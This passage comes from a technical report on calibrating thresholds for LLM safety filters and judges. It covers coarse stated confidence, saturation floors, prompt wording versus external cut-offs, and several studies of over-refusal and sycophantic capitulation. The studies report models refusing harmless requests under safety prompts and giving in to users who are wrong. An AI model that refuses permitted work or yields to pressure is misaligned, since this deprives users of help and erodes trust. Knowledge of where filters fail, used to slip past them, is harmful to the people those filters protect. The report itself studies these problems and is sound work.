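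| 5 | 600 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The scores rank messages well, with an AUROC of 0.94, slightly better than the 0.92 of the classifier with d′ = 2. They are poorly calibrated, since only 70% of the messages scored 95 are unsafe, and only 22% of those scored 80. Recalibration can fix this by replacing 95 with 0.70, 80 with 0.22, and so on. But it doesn't improve granularity, which is how finely the operating point can be adjusted. An operator who wants an FPR of 1% still can't get it, because a cut-off at 95 gives 3% and any higher cut-off flags nothing.

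Stated confidence tends to be too high. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 most often wrote 95, and 85% of the answers with that score were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

The Gemini figure should be read with some caution. Gemini answered 78% of all questions correctly, so a stated confidence of 100 seems to have given almost no information about whether an answer was right. With so many answers tied at 100, the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones could hardly exceed 0.58, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79. Averaging over three datasets may explain part of the discrepancy.

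A model's stated confidence often ranks cases better than its overconfidence suggests. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* tested nine models on three yes-or-no tasks, giving 25 usable combinations of model and task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking quality averaged 0.80 after the conversion, although the weakest combinations scored about 0.41. The paper argues that stated confidence is better than its reputation, partly because earlier evaluations measured confidence in the chosen answer when the task called for the probability of a class.

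### How few numbers models use

The more persistent weakness is that the stated scores take few distinct values. In *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025) asked three models for the probability of the positive class on 11 datasets, from sentiment classification to heart disease detection. Across the pooled data, Claude 3 Sonnet gave 16 distinct values, Amazon's Nova Pro gave 23, and a 32-billion-parameter open model gave 21. The open model's token probabilities took 41,671 distinct values on the same data.

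A count of values can mislead because many of them may lie close together, so Beyazit and colleagues also measured how wide an FPR interval must be to be sure of containing an operating point, wherever it lies. The required width was 19 to 27 percentage points with stated probabilities and about 3 with token probabilities.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* considered an operator who accepts a model's confident verdicts, whether yes or no, and sends the rest to a human. Stated confidence gave this operator between 1 and 13 levels to choose from, with a median of 6. In the median case, 58% of the examples shared a single level, so the operator had to accept or reject them all together. GPT-5-nano gave practically the same confidence every time, so its score added no information to its yes or no. Stronger models were not much better, and Dai and Wang found the same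 pattern in more recent ones. GPT-5.2 used 21 of the 101 available numbers and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17. In each of the six models they tested, the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of the responses. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these results are the closest evidence in this report to the current frontier.

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, with more than half of its answers at exactly 95%, so an operator has few cut-offs to choose from. Suppose the operator wants at least 98% accuracy on the sentences the model handles alone. Sending the least confident 23.6% to human reviewers gives 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next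 available cut-off gives 98.7% but sends 39.7% to reviewers, so the operator has to send another 16% of the sentences to make up a shortfall of a tenth of a percentage point.

The example depends somewhat on chance, since one more correct answer among the about 660 accepted sentences would have met the target at the lower rejection rate. But the rejection rate jumps from 23.6% to 39.7% whatever the target, which is a problem for any operator who needs a rate in between.

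Coarse scores can also look better in published comparisons than they are in use. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of estimating confidence by the area under a curve of accuracy against rejection rate. Many researchers join the curve's points with straight lines instead of steps, which can overstate the area for coarse scores. One of the five methods was to ask the model the same question four times and count how often the answers agreed. It ranked first with straight lines, at 0.81, and last with steps, at 0.68.

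### The saturation floor

Ties do the most damage at the top of the scale. Let a be the share of harmless messages that receive the highest score the model ever gives, M. Every cut-off at or below M flags all of them, and every cut-off above M flags nothing at all. So for any cut-off τ,

FPR(τ) ≥ a if τ ≤ M, and FPR(τ) = 0 if τ > M.

Any deterministic cut-off that flags anything has an FPR of at least a. In the four-score example, a is 3%, so a stream with 9,900 harmless messages would produce at least 297 false alarms, when the operator wanted 99.

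Recalibration can't separate messages with the same score, and labelling more data only gives a more precise estimate of the floor. Conformal risk control doesn't help either. If 30 of 1,000 harmless calibration messages tie for the top score and the target FPR is 1%, it flags nothing and recall is zero. Such a floor would also explain the test sets where Chegini and colleagues found that stated scores gave zero recall at 1% FPR.

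The floor on the false positive rate (FPR) matters most to operators who need few false alarms. If 3% of harmless messages tie at the highest score, a screening tool that runs at an FPR of 20% is unaffected, but a filter in front of a popular chatbot may be unusable because nearly all of its traffic is harmless.

Rounding can create similar ties among token probabilities. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, 65% to 94% of the token-based confidences from Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini were above 0.99, and rounding to four decimals made many of them identical. Storing log-odds avoids these ties, but a stated confidence has no further digits to recover.

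### Where the round numbers come from

Beyazit and colleagues examined the stated probabilities digit by digit. The first decimal varied a good deal, but the models mostly ended their numbers in 0 or 5 whatever the task. They attribute this to training text in which people give estimates as round numbers. The model may hold a finer estimate internally and lose the detail when it writes a number. This is a hypothesis, but it is consistent with the similar shapes of the open model's stated and token-based curves.

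Research on model internals supports the same conclusion. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as it rated its confidence in short answers. They found that information about confidence was already present at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. When they copied the internal activity at that position from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. This activity also predicted the stated confidence better than the token probabilities alone did. The stated confidence therefore seems to reflect a real assessment of the answer, even if the model expresses it coarsely.

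Asking the model for more digits has worked badly, because the added digits were mostly noise. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* tested a request for three decimals and found that the ranking got worse in all six combinations. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.94 to 0.58, below what random scores would give. Beyazit and colleagues were more successful at increasing the number of distinct values, using prompts that told the open model to extract numerical features and combine them by a formula. The number rose from 28 to 179, but the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

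Changing the scale has smaller and more mixed effects. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its ability at the task itself, with 1 meaning that the confidence captured all the available information. A scale from 0 to 20 did better than 0 to 100 for every model they compared. The measure rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The shorter scale improved the ranking of answers without adding granularity. It has 21 steps, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it mainly removes numbers that the models seldom used.

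Unusual scales worked badly. With a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2 fell to 0.69, because the models crowded their answers even closer to the top instead of spreading them over the new range. With a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of the responses, and 9% to 21% fell clearly outside the permitted range. An operator therefore can't convert a cut-off from one scale to another by arithmetic and has to fit the new one on labelled data. For example, 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 corresponds arithmetically to 96 on a scale from 60 to 100, but the two cut-offs will select different cases.

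### Getting a finer score

Beyazit and colleagues propose adding noise to the stated scores. Their simplest version raises each score by a random amount smaller than the distance to the next score in use. This puts messages with equal scores in a random order without changing the order of messages with different scores. On the combined datasets, it increased the number of distinct values from 15 to 18,673 and narrowed the FPR interval from 21 percentage points to about 1. The area under the precision-recall curve hardly changed, going from 0.73 to 0.72.

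The saturation floor applies only to deterministic cut-offs, so an operator can get below it by adding noise to the scores. In the four-score example, the operator could place the cut-off so that it flags a random third of the messages scored 95. The FPR would then be the desired 1%, and recall would be 23%. A classifier with continuous scores and a d′ of 2 would catch 37% at the same FPR. Noise doesn't help separate the unsafe messages from the safe ones with the same score. Two identical messages can also get different verdicts, which an operator may find hard to defend to the person whose message the filter blocked.

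A more elaborate version trains a small neural network on labelled examples. The network learns how much noise to add and also corrects the scores, which helps if, for example, messages scored 80 are unsafe more often than those scored 85. With two stated scores per message, it reached an area of 0.79 on the combined data, about the same as averaging 20 stated scores (0.78). On the separate datasets, many of them small, it did little better than plain noise.

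*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* reports that in 17 of 18 combinations, adding noise did not change the share of cases an operator could automate within a fixed error budget. This is compatible with the results of Beyazit and colleagues, who were trying to create more operating points, not more information.

The remedy from Merdjanovska and colleagues does add information. When a model writes "95", it has computed a probability for every digit it could have written in each place. Their method takes the average over those digits:

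score = 10 × Σ d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The score is then 87 + 4.5 = 91.5. Another message for which the model also writes "95" will usually get a slightly different score, and the tie disappears. (The formula ignores the fact that the units digit depends on the tens digit, which matters little because the tens digit dominates.)

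On the film reviews, the operator who wanted 98% accuracy now had to reject only 28.1% of the sentences instead of 39.7%. Across four datasets, the number of distinct confidence values rose from at most 12 to at least 630. The average AUROC rose only from 0.66 to 0.67 and the calibration error stayed the same, so nearly all of the benefit was in granularity. However, the method needs token probabilities, and operators turn to stated confidence because their interfaces don't provide them. An operator who has token probabilities can also use those of the label words directly, although in these tests they ranked answers slightly worse, with an AUROC of 0.62.

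With text alone, the remaining option is to ask more than once. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* asked the model ten narrower questions about each case and combined the answers with a regression fitted on labelled data. The median number of score levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% of all cases to 3%. But the ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations. Asking ten paraphrases of the original question instead improved it in 9, mostly for weaker models. The operator pays for ten calls per message, and the ranking may get worse if the model was already good.

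### The prompt can decide which score looks better

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better signal, perhaps partly because they measure the two under different prompts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They then kept the answers and stated confidences fixed and changed only the text before each answer when they read its token probability.

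When token probability was measured after the bare question, it ranked right answers above wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. When it was measured for the same answers after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability, its AUROC rose to 0.76, above that of stated confidence. Token probability improved in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, and in 8 of them the two signals switched order by more than sampling error could explain. Similar shifts appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

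Most of the change came from the instruction. Adding a request for a short guess, which did not mention confidence, was enough to remove the average advantage of stated confidence. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference.

Kim and Kang scored whole answers to questions, not the words "safe" and "unsafe", so the effect may be smaller for a filter. Chegini and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using the same prompt for both scores, and found that token probabilities did better at strict cut-offs. That result may not hold under another prompt, so an operator choosing between the two signals should compare them under the exact prompt the filter will use.

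### SteerConf: five levels of requested confidence

An operator might also use wording to change a model's stated confidence on purpose. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Confidence with Semantic Steering*, using a method they later presented at NeurIPS as *SteerConf*. The method asks the model each question under five prompts: "very cautious", "cautious", plain, "confident" and "very confident". The cautious prompt tells the model to "avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence". The very cautious one adds that it should "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers". The two confident prompts mirror these.

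The researchers had hoped that stated confidence would rise steadily from one prompt to the next. For GPT-3.5, answering without written reasoning on seven datasets, the average confidence changed as follows relative to the plain prompt:

| Prompt | Mean change, in percentage points | Range over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | −19.7 | −26.0 to −14.7 |
| Cautious | −0.8 | −1.6 to 0.0 |
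| Confident | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.1 |
| Very confident | +1.9 | −0.7 to +5.4 |

The five prompts did not produce confidence scores in the intended order on any dataset. Asking the model to be confident lowered its scores on all seven datasets, and on four of them lowered them more than asking it to be cautious did. One possible reason is that all four steering prompts begin by telling the model that it is making important decisions, which may itself lower confidence a little. The extreme prompts mostly moved scores in the intended direction, but by very different amounts. GPT-3.5 was already so confident that the "very confident" prompt could raise its scores only a little.

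The evidence for the other two models is weaker. Zhou and colleagues show the shifts for Llama 3 70B only as histograms, which they describe as consistent with the GPT-3.5 results, and they don't report the shifts for GPT-4. The numerical evidence that wording can steer confidence in a regulated way therefore comes from one old model, and mainly from one prompt. That prompt explicitly asks for low numbers, so the low scores show that the model can follow such a request but don't show that it judges its answers more carefully.

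Even so, the very cautious prompt changed how the scores ranked answers, so it did not simply lower every score by 20 points. On an object-counting task, GPT-3.5's stated confidence under the plain prompt differed from its accuracy by 46 points on average and ranked answers no better than chance. The very cautious prompt raised the AUROC by 29 points on that task and by 12 on questions about business ethics. On the other five datasets, the change was between −1.5 and +3.7 points. An instruction may therefore be able to separate answers that tie at the top of the scale, but the operator would then need a new cut-off, because an answer that used to score 95 might now score 75.

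SteerConf doesn't use any of the five prompts as a setting. It combines them into one score:

score = μ × A × 1/(1 + σ/μ)

Here μ is the mean of the five stated confidences, σ is their standard deviation, and A is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. If the confidences are 60, 85, 90, 90 and 95 and four of the answers agree, then μ is 84, σ is 12.4, A is 0.8, and the score is 59. The method corrects overconfidence by lowering the score when the confidences vary or the answers differ. It probably also gives many more distinct values than a single stated number, though Zhou and colleagues did not measure this.

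When the models wrote out their reasoning, SteerConf's combined score raised the average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.75 for GPT-3.5, from 0.58 to 0.77 for Llama 3 and from 0.66 to 0.81 for GPT-4. Much of this gain seems to come from asking the model five times rather than from the steering. On five of the datasets, GPT-3.5 reached 0.73 when the researchers repeated one prompt five times and measured agreement, compared with 0.75 with SteerConf and 0.56 with a single call. The steering prompts made more difference to calibration, with an average error of 12 points for SteerConf and 19 for plain repetition. An operator using SteerConf still has to set the operating point with an external cut-off on the combined score.

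## What cautionary wording changes: the cut-off or the ability to discriminate

Operators add "be careful" to a classifier's prompt, or give a safety judge a strict rubric instead of a lenient one, hoping to move the model along its ROC curve. But the new wording could also put the model on a better or worse curve, or even change the task, for example by making the model ask the user a question when it should give a verdict.

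By the formulas for d′ and c, changing only the cut-off shifts z(H) and z(FA) by the same amount, because each is a constant minus c. Suppose the classifier with d′ = 2 has a recall of 84% and an FPR of 16%, and adding a cautionary sentence lowers them to 69% and 6.7%. Both z values have fallen by 0.5, so only the cut-off has changed. If recall had instead dropped to 50% at the same FPR of 6.7%, z(H) would have fallen by 1 and z(FA) by only 0.5. Then d′ would be 1.5, meaning that the sentence had reduced false alarms but also made the classifier less able to discriminate.

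### Thirteen models under 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth ran the broadest test so far. They tested 13 models, keeping the requests fixed and changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation. Ten open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters each received 850 requests from two public test sets, 600 of them unsafe and 250 safe but sensitive-sounding. The three frontier models received the 28 to 30 requests mentioned earlier. All the models were responding to the requests rather than classifying them, so refusals are counted here instead of flags.

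The system prompts fell into eight families with different priorities. "Answer" prompts told the model to prioritize direct help, and "Refuse" prompts told it to prioritize preventing harm. The other six told it to clarify unclear requests, rely on evidence, offer safe alternatives, respect the order of authority among instructions, distrust instructions inside quoted text, or process a supplied text without obeying it. Each family had three levels of explicitness, with three paraphrases at each level. A vague "Refuse" prompt read "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit version listed the kinds of request to refuse, and the most explicit version added instructions for doubtful cases.

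Gupta and Tanwisuth then measured how much of the variation in c and d′ each factor explained. They used partial η², which is the share of variation a factor explains, leaving out what the other factors explain.

| Factor | Partial η² for the criterion c | Partial η² for discrimination d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .942 | .914 |
| Prompt family | .286 | .080 |
| Explicitness | .188 | .014 |

Prompt family explained much more of the variation in the criterion (c) than in discrimination (d′). Mean c was .302 under "Refuse" prompts and .553 under "Answer" prompts, and all 13 models refused more readily under "Refuse". Models also refused more readily when the wording was more explicit. Mean c fell from .506 with vague prompts to .435 with explicit ones and .363 with the most explicit ones, while d′ was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, and chance could easily produce those differences in d′.

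Prompt family affected the criterion more than twice as much as it affected discrimination, measured by how far each effect moved the z-transformed hit and false-alarm rates. The largest gap in c between families was 0.25, and d′ differed by 0.21 between "Answer" prompts (2.46) and "Evidence" prompts (2.25). These raw differences look closer than the table suggests, but a change in c moves both z values by its full amount, while a change in d′ moves each by only half.

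Even the 0.21 may overstate the effect on discrimination. "Answer" prompts also produced the highest c, and a higher cut-off can raise the calculated d′ without any improvement in discrimination. With the unequal spreads in the earlier example, raising c by 0.25 would add about 0.12 to d′.

### What the experiment leaves open

The three levels of explicitness don't rank the prompts by strictness. None of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse", while in seven of the eight families, including "Answer", the most explicit prompts tell the model to refuse or decline in certain cases. So c may have fallen because the longer prompts mention refusal rather than because they are more explicit. The paper illustrates the top level with "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default", but the prompts it lists mostly tell the model to ask a question when it is unsure. The experiment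 therefore can't show that spelling out an instruction more fully makes a classifier stricter.

Refusal is also an imperfect measure of classification, because a model can recognize a dangerous request and respond with a question or a harmless alternative, both of which the analysis counts as failures to flag. Across all the prompted conditions, including tests of conflicting instructions, about a third of the responses were requests for clarification. "Clarify" prompts raised that share from 32% to 47% and had a lower d′ (2.28) than "Answer" prompts. Under these prompts, the models may have been no worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and may only have asked questions when they would otherwise have refused.

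A small Llama model sorted the responses into categories without seeing the requests. One human rater checked 105 of its labels. The model agreed with the rater on 18 of 21 refusals, which is good enough for the main result, but on only 5 of 27 responses that the rater considered safe help.

Gupta and Tanwisuth fitted the ROC curves in their paper rather than measuring them. They computed an average d′ for each model and drew the curve that the equal-variance formula gives for that value. They didn't vary a cut-off on a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether an external threshold on the same models would have done better than the prompts.

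The evidence for the frontier models is limited because only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models received were unsafe. For a given prompt, a different decision on one of those eight changes recall by 12.5 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the analysis on just these 28 requests, prompt family still explained more of the variation in the criterion (.215) than in discrimination (.060).

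### How large the effect is

Gupta and Tanwisuth give averages of c, which are hard to relate to an operator's error rates. As an illustration, take a classifier with d′ = 2.4, close to the average in their experiment, and the stream of 10,000 messages with 100 unsafe ones:

| Setting | c | Recall | FPR | Harmless messages flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of "Refuse" prompts | 0.30 | 82% | 6.7% | 659 |
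| Mean of "Answer" prompts | 0.55 | 74% | 4.0% | 394 |
| Needed for an FPR of 1% | 1.13 | 53% | 1.0% | 99 |

Switching from the family that refuses most readily to the one that refuses least readily removes 265 false alarms, a useful change that an operator would notice. But reaching an FPR of 1% would then require raising c by another 0.57, more than twice the difference in c between the two families. Changing the wording from vague to most explicit has a smaller effect than switching families, raising the FPR from 4.4% to 5.9% and recall from 76% to 80%.

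These figures are for an average model, and the choice of model mattered far more than the prompt. Dong and colleagues found something similar for tool use and other yes-or-no decisions. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well, 18 answered "yes" less often than the stated rule warranted, and nearly all of those they retested still did so under five rephrasings.

### Telling a model to be cautious

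In their prompts, Gupta and Tanwisuth set priorities and seldom explicitly asked for caution. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a cautionary prompt in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave 20 open models 22,831 multiple-choice questions about pictures. Every question offered "None of the above", which was the right answer for about one in seven. The cautionary prompt encouraged the models to choose that option when the picture did not provide enough evidence.

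When asked for caution, the models picked "None of the above" on 37% of the questions where it was right, up from 26%, and on 11% of the questions where it was wrong, up from 5%. The mean c fell from 1.27 to 0.86, and c fell, as intended, in 18 of the 20 models. The mean d′ fell from 1.15 to 1.02. It fell by more than 0.1 in ten models and rose by more than 0.1 in only two, so asking for caution seems to have made discrimination slightly worse, if it had any effect.

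Overall accuracy averaged 65% without the cautionary prompt, but a few models did much worse with it. Accuracy fell by 27 points each for DeepSeek-VL2 and Molmo-D and by 11 points for Cambrian. These three models account for about four-fifths of the average loss in accuracy. DeepSeek-VL2 and Molmo-D lost nearly as much when the researchers only shuffled the answer options, so they may lose accuracy with any change to the prompt. Tong and colleagues also tested seven larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, but not with the cautionary prompt.

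*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) includes a more current model and studies how models react when a user disputes their answer. A simulated user pushed each model to change both right and wrong answers. Giving in counts as the positive response, so it is a hit when the user is right and a false alarm when the user is wrong. For three models, the researchers compared a plain system prompt with two cautionary ones. One added "Be careful not to simply agree with the user." The other told the model to change its answer only for an argument or fact that held up on a second look.

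With GPT-6 Luna, the longer instruction raised c by 0.82 when the user claimed to be an authority. The model gave in less often to users, whether they were wrong or right, and d′ did not improve. When the user simply disagreed, d′ fell by 0.37.

Llama 3.3 70B had been giving in to almost everyone. Under claims of authority, the instruction cut its concessions to wrong users from 97% to 11% and to right users from 99% to 38%. By the formulas, c rose from about −2.1 to 0.8, although the first figure is very imprecise because the initial rates were so close to 100%. Llama's d′ also rose under some kinds of pressure. Basta and colleagues attribute part of this rise to Llama's initial behaviour, since a model that gives in to everyone cannot show any ability to discriminate. The third model, Ministral 3B, gave in about as often as before. The same instruction thus had an enormous effect on one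 model, a large one on another and almost none on the third.

Laubrock had the same difficulty with extreme rates when testing whether wording changes only the criterion. In 14 of the comparisons, the models' rates were far enough from 0% and 100% to measure both the criterion and d′ properly. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14, and d′ shifted reliably in three.

### A guarded prompt that produced more calls

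These experiments mostly agree on direction, but Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, report a case where the order did not hold. They measured how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, called an outside tool when none was suitable and how often it failed to call one it needed. They tested a neutral system prompt, a short "guarded" one and an emphatic "directive" one that told the model when it must not call a tool. They also ran each prompt with the model's written reasoning switched on.

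If a call counts as the positive response, their error rates give the following values of d′ and c:

| Prompt | Reasoning | Recall | FPR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Off | 97% | 34% | 2.3 | −0.8 |
| Neutral | Off | 83% | 30% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Directive | Off | 86% | 26% | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| Guarded | On | 84% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Neutral | On | 81% | 0.7% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Directive | On | 80% | 0.4% | 3.5 | 0.9 |

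With reasoning off, replacing the neutral prompt with the guarded one to reduce calls would have increased both needed and unneeded calls. The directive prompt reduced unneeded calls as intended but slightly increased needed ones.

Ke and colleagues conclude that wording only shifts the operating point, and not monotonically, but their error rates suggest that it also changed discrimination. The directive prompt produced fewer errors of both kinds than the neutral one, and moving the cut-off alone cannot reduce both. They also describe reasoning as a bias toward not calling. But under the neutral prompt, reasoning cut unneeded calls from 30% to under 1% and raised missed calls by only two points, so most of the change was better discrimination.

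These results come from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the three prompts fell into a regular order when reasoning was on. Still, the result shows that an operator can't tell from a prompt's tone which way it will move a model. Ke and colleagues did better by editing the model's internal activity when a detector predicted a mistake, but that is a different kind of control from an instruction.

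### When the shift depends on the kind of case

A prompt can move the totals in the right direction and still affect some cases far more than others. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models speak up about a risk that the user mentioned earlier in a conversation. In one example, the user puts a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says they have arrived. A good assistant reminds them to take the cello.

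The researchers took 260 cases of three kinds. In 200 of them, the risk was still present, and in half of those the user's last message also contained an unrelated request, such as one for a restaurant recommendation. In the remaining 60, the problem had already gone away, so a reminder would be a false alarm. They then added an extreme instruction to the prompts of two models. They told GPT-5.2, which gave too many reminders, that it should step in only when "ABSOLUTELY NECESSARY" and that "False alarms are heavily penalized." They told GPT-4o, which gave too few, that "it is better to over-remind than to let the user forget."

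| Model and instruction | Kind of case | Reminders before | Reminders after | Shift in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, conservative | Risk present | 99% | 95% | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.2, conservative | Risk present, plus another request | 92% | 57% | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, conservative | No risk left | 58% | 45% | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o, proactive | Risk present | 60% | 88% | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o, proactive | Risk present, plus another request | 19% | 65% | +1.3 |
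| GPT-4o, proactive | No risk left | 12% | 47% | +1.1 |

All six rates moved in the requested direction. For GPT-4o, the shifts in z are similar, so the instruction acted much like a lower cut-off, but for GPT-5.2 the shifts differ. The conservative instruction reduced GPT-5.2's false alarms by 13 percentage points, but it also reduced recall by 35 points when the user had also asked for something else. Because the samples are small, each shift is uncertain by at least 0.2, but that does not explain the difference between shifts of −0.3 and −1.2.

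Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 became hesitant and focused on the user's immediate request at the expense of the earlier risk. If so, the instruction changed how the model weighed the request against the risk, as well as its cut-off. The test had no cases that combined a resolved risk with another request, so it can't show how false alarms would have changed in such cases. An operator who had tested only the simple cases would have thought the conservative prompt worthwhile, because it reduced false alarms by 13 points and recall by 4.

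The conservative prompt also described the false-alarm cases almost exactly. It told the model to stay silent if the user had already realized or resolved the issue, but GPT-5.2 still gave a reminder in 45% of those cases. Both models are now well behind the best current models, and newer ones may follow such a rule better.

The effect of cautionary wording can also depend on the form of the answer. According to *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), safety prompts made models refuse more harmless requests when they answered questions about a picture, up to 44% for one model on one test set. The same prompts had little effect when the models had to locate things in the picture.

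### Temperature is not a cut-off either

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. It might seem a cleaner control than wording because the operator sets it as a number outside the prompt. The software divides every logit by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a low temperature favors the most likely word and a high one makes the others more likely.

Cacioli tested a preregistered prediction that temperature acts like a criterion. If so, changing the temperature would shift c without changing the ranking of answers, just as changing the rewards for hits and false alarms does with human observers. Three small models answered 8,000 questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0.

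Both the criterion and discrimination rose with temperature. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC for using an answer's probability to tell right answers from wrong ones increased by 0.07 to 0.15. Higher temperatures did not make the models more accurate. Llama-3-8B's base version answered 59% of one set of questions correctly at a temperature of 0.1 and 34% at 2.0. Temperature changed which answers the model wrote and how widely their probabilities spread, so each setting produced a new set of answers with its own ROC curve.

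Temperature is a numerical setting, but it doesn't work like an external threshold for a filter that writes a single label. Suppose one message has a log-odds of 2 for "unsafe" and another has −2. At a temperature close to 0, the filter always flags the first and never the second. At 1, it flags the first 88% of the time and the second 12% of the time. At 2, the rates are 73% and 27%. Raising the temperature makes the verdicts more random without favoring either label, and lowering it only brings the filter back to a cut-off of 0.5.

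In an exploratory part of the study, Cacioli also tried system prompts that encouraged liberal or conservative answering, but they did not produce graded shifts. The conservative prompt moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered discrimination by 0.11 to 0.25. It also changed the task, because the two assistant models declined to answer 8% to 11% of the questions. Small models may be bad at following such a prompt.

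### When the direction is enough

The finding that prompts shift the criterion (c) and not discrimination (d′) is mostly good news for someone who wants to control the operating point, because moving an external threshold has the same effect. Researchers often present the finding as a disappointment because they had hoped that careful wording would make models better at the task.

The change was usually in the right direction too, at least when the prompt named the behavior to increase or reduce. This was true for all 13 models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's comparison of "Refuse" and "Answer", for 18 of Tong and colleagues' 20 models, and for both models in TriggerBench. These results are totals, so they don't show whether the order holds item by item.

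Many users need no more than this. Suppose a company's support chatbot refuses too many harmless questions, and the company has no particular error rate in mind. It can add a sentence asking for direct answers to safe requests, look at a few hundred conversations a week later, and strengthen or soften the sentence. If the first attempt moves c by 0.2 when 0.4 would have been better, little is lost. An operator who has promised a client an FPR of 1% needs more precise control.

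Operators who already use an external threshold have less reason to add a cautionary sentence, because it helps them only if it improves the ranking of messages. The same is true of the certainty request that Chegini and colleagues tested. Among the models in Tong and colleagues' study, a clear loss of discrimination was five times as common as a clear gain.

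## Numerical thresholds written into the prompt

A word such as "cautious" doesn't specify how far to shift the operating point. An operator can write a number instead, for example "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", but this is as exact as an external threshold only if the model estimates a probability and compares it with the number. Researchers have tested such instructions mostly on factual questions, where the model can decline to answer if its confidence is too low.

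### A scoring rule with a threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0, guessing can't lower the score. They propose writing a different scoring rule into the prompt, with an explicit confidence threshold t. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" still earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The loss is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9.

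Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is above t. A model that wants points should therefore answer above the threshold and decline below it. This is the cost formula for flagging messages again, with a wrong answer in place of the false alarm and a withheld right answer in place of the miss. A later version of the rule gives t points for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answering is then worth p and declining is worth t, so the comparison is the same.

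Kalai and colleagues later tried the rule on four frontier models, using 4,326 factual questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports their average scores per question, on the scale where declining every question earns 0:

| Model | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
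| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

All four models declined more questions as t rose, as intended, but all four would have scored higher by declining everything. At t = 0.9, the prompt asked the models to answer only if they were more than 90% confident. A model that answers a share k of the questions and gets a share a of those right then scores k × (10a − 9). Claude Opus 4.5 scored −1.01, so at most 80% of its answers were right. For Gemini 3 Pro, the limit is 75%.

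We can't determine from these scores why the models missed the target, because even a model that compares its confidence with t perfectly will answer too often if it is overconfident.

### A model's accuracy is not the class of a message

Testing when a model declines to answer is an indirect way to study this report's question. The model has to apply a threshold to its own chance of being right, whereas a safety filter has to apply one to the probability that a message is unsafe.

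A confidence threshold for answering differs from one for flagging, even for a filter that only says "safe" or "unsafe". "Answer only if you are 90% sure" applies to both verdicts, so it sets two cut-offs on the probability of harm. The filter should flag above 0.9, pass below 0.1 and decline in between. "Flag only if you are 90% certain" sets only the upper cut-off. Experiments on abstention also don't measure recall or FPR, and a model may be worse at judging which trivia questions it can answer than at recognizing a threat. But these experiments do test whether a model compares its own estimate with a number in the prompt, which both tasks require.
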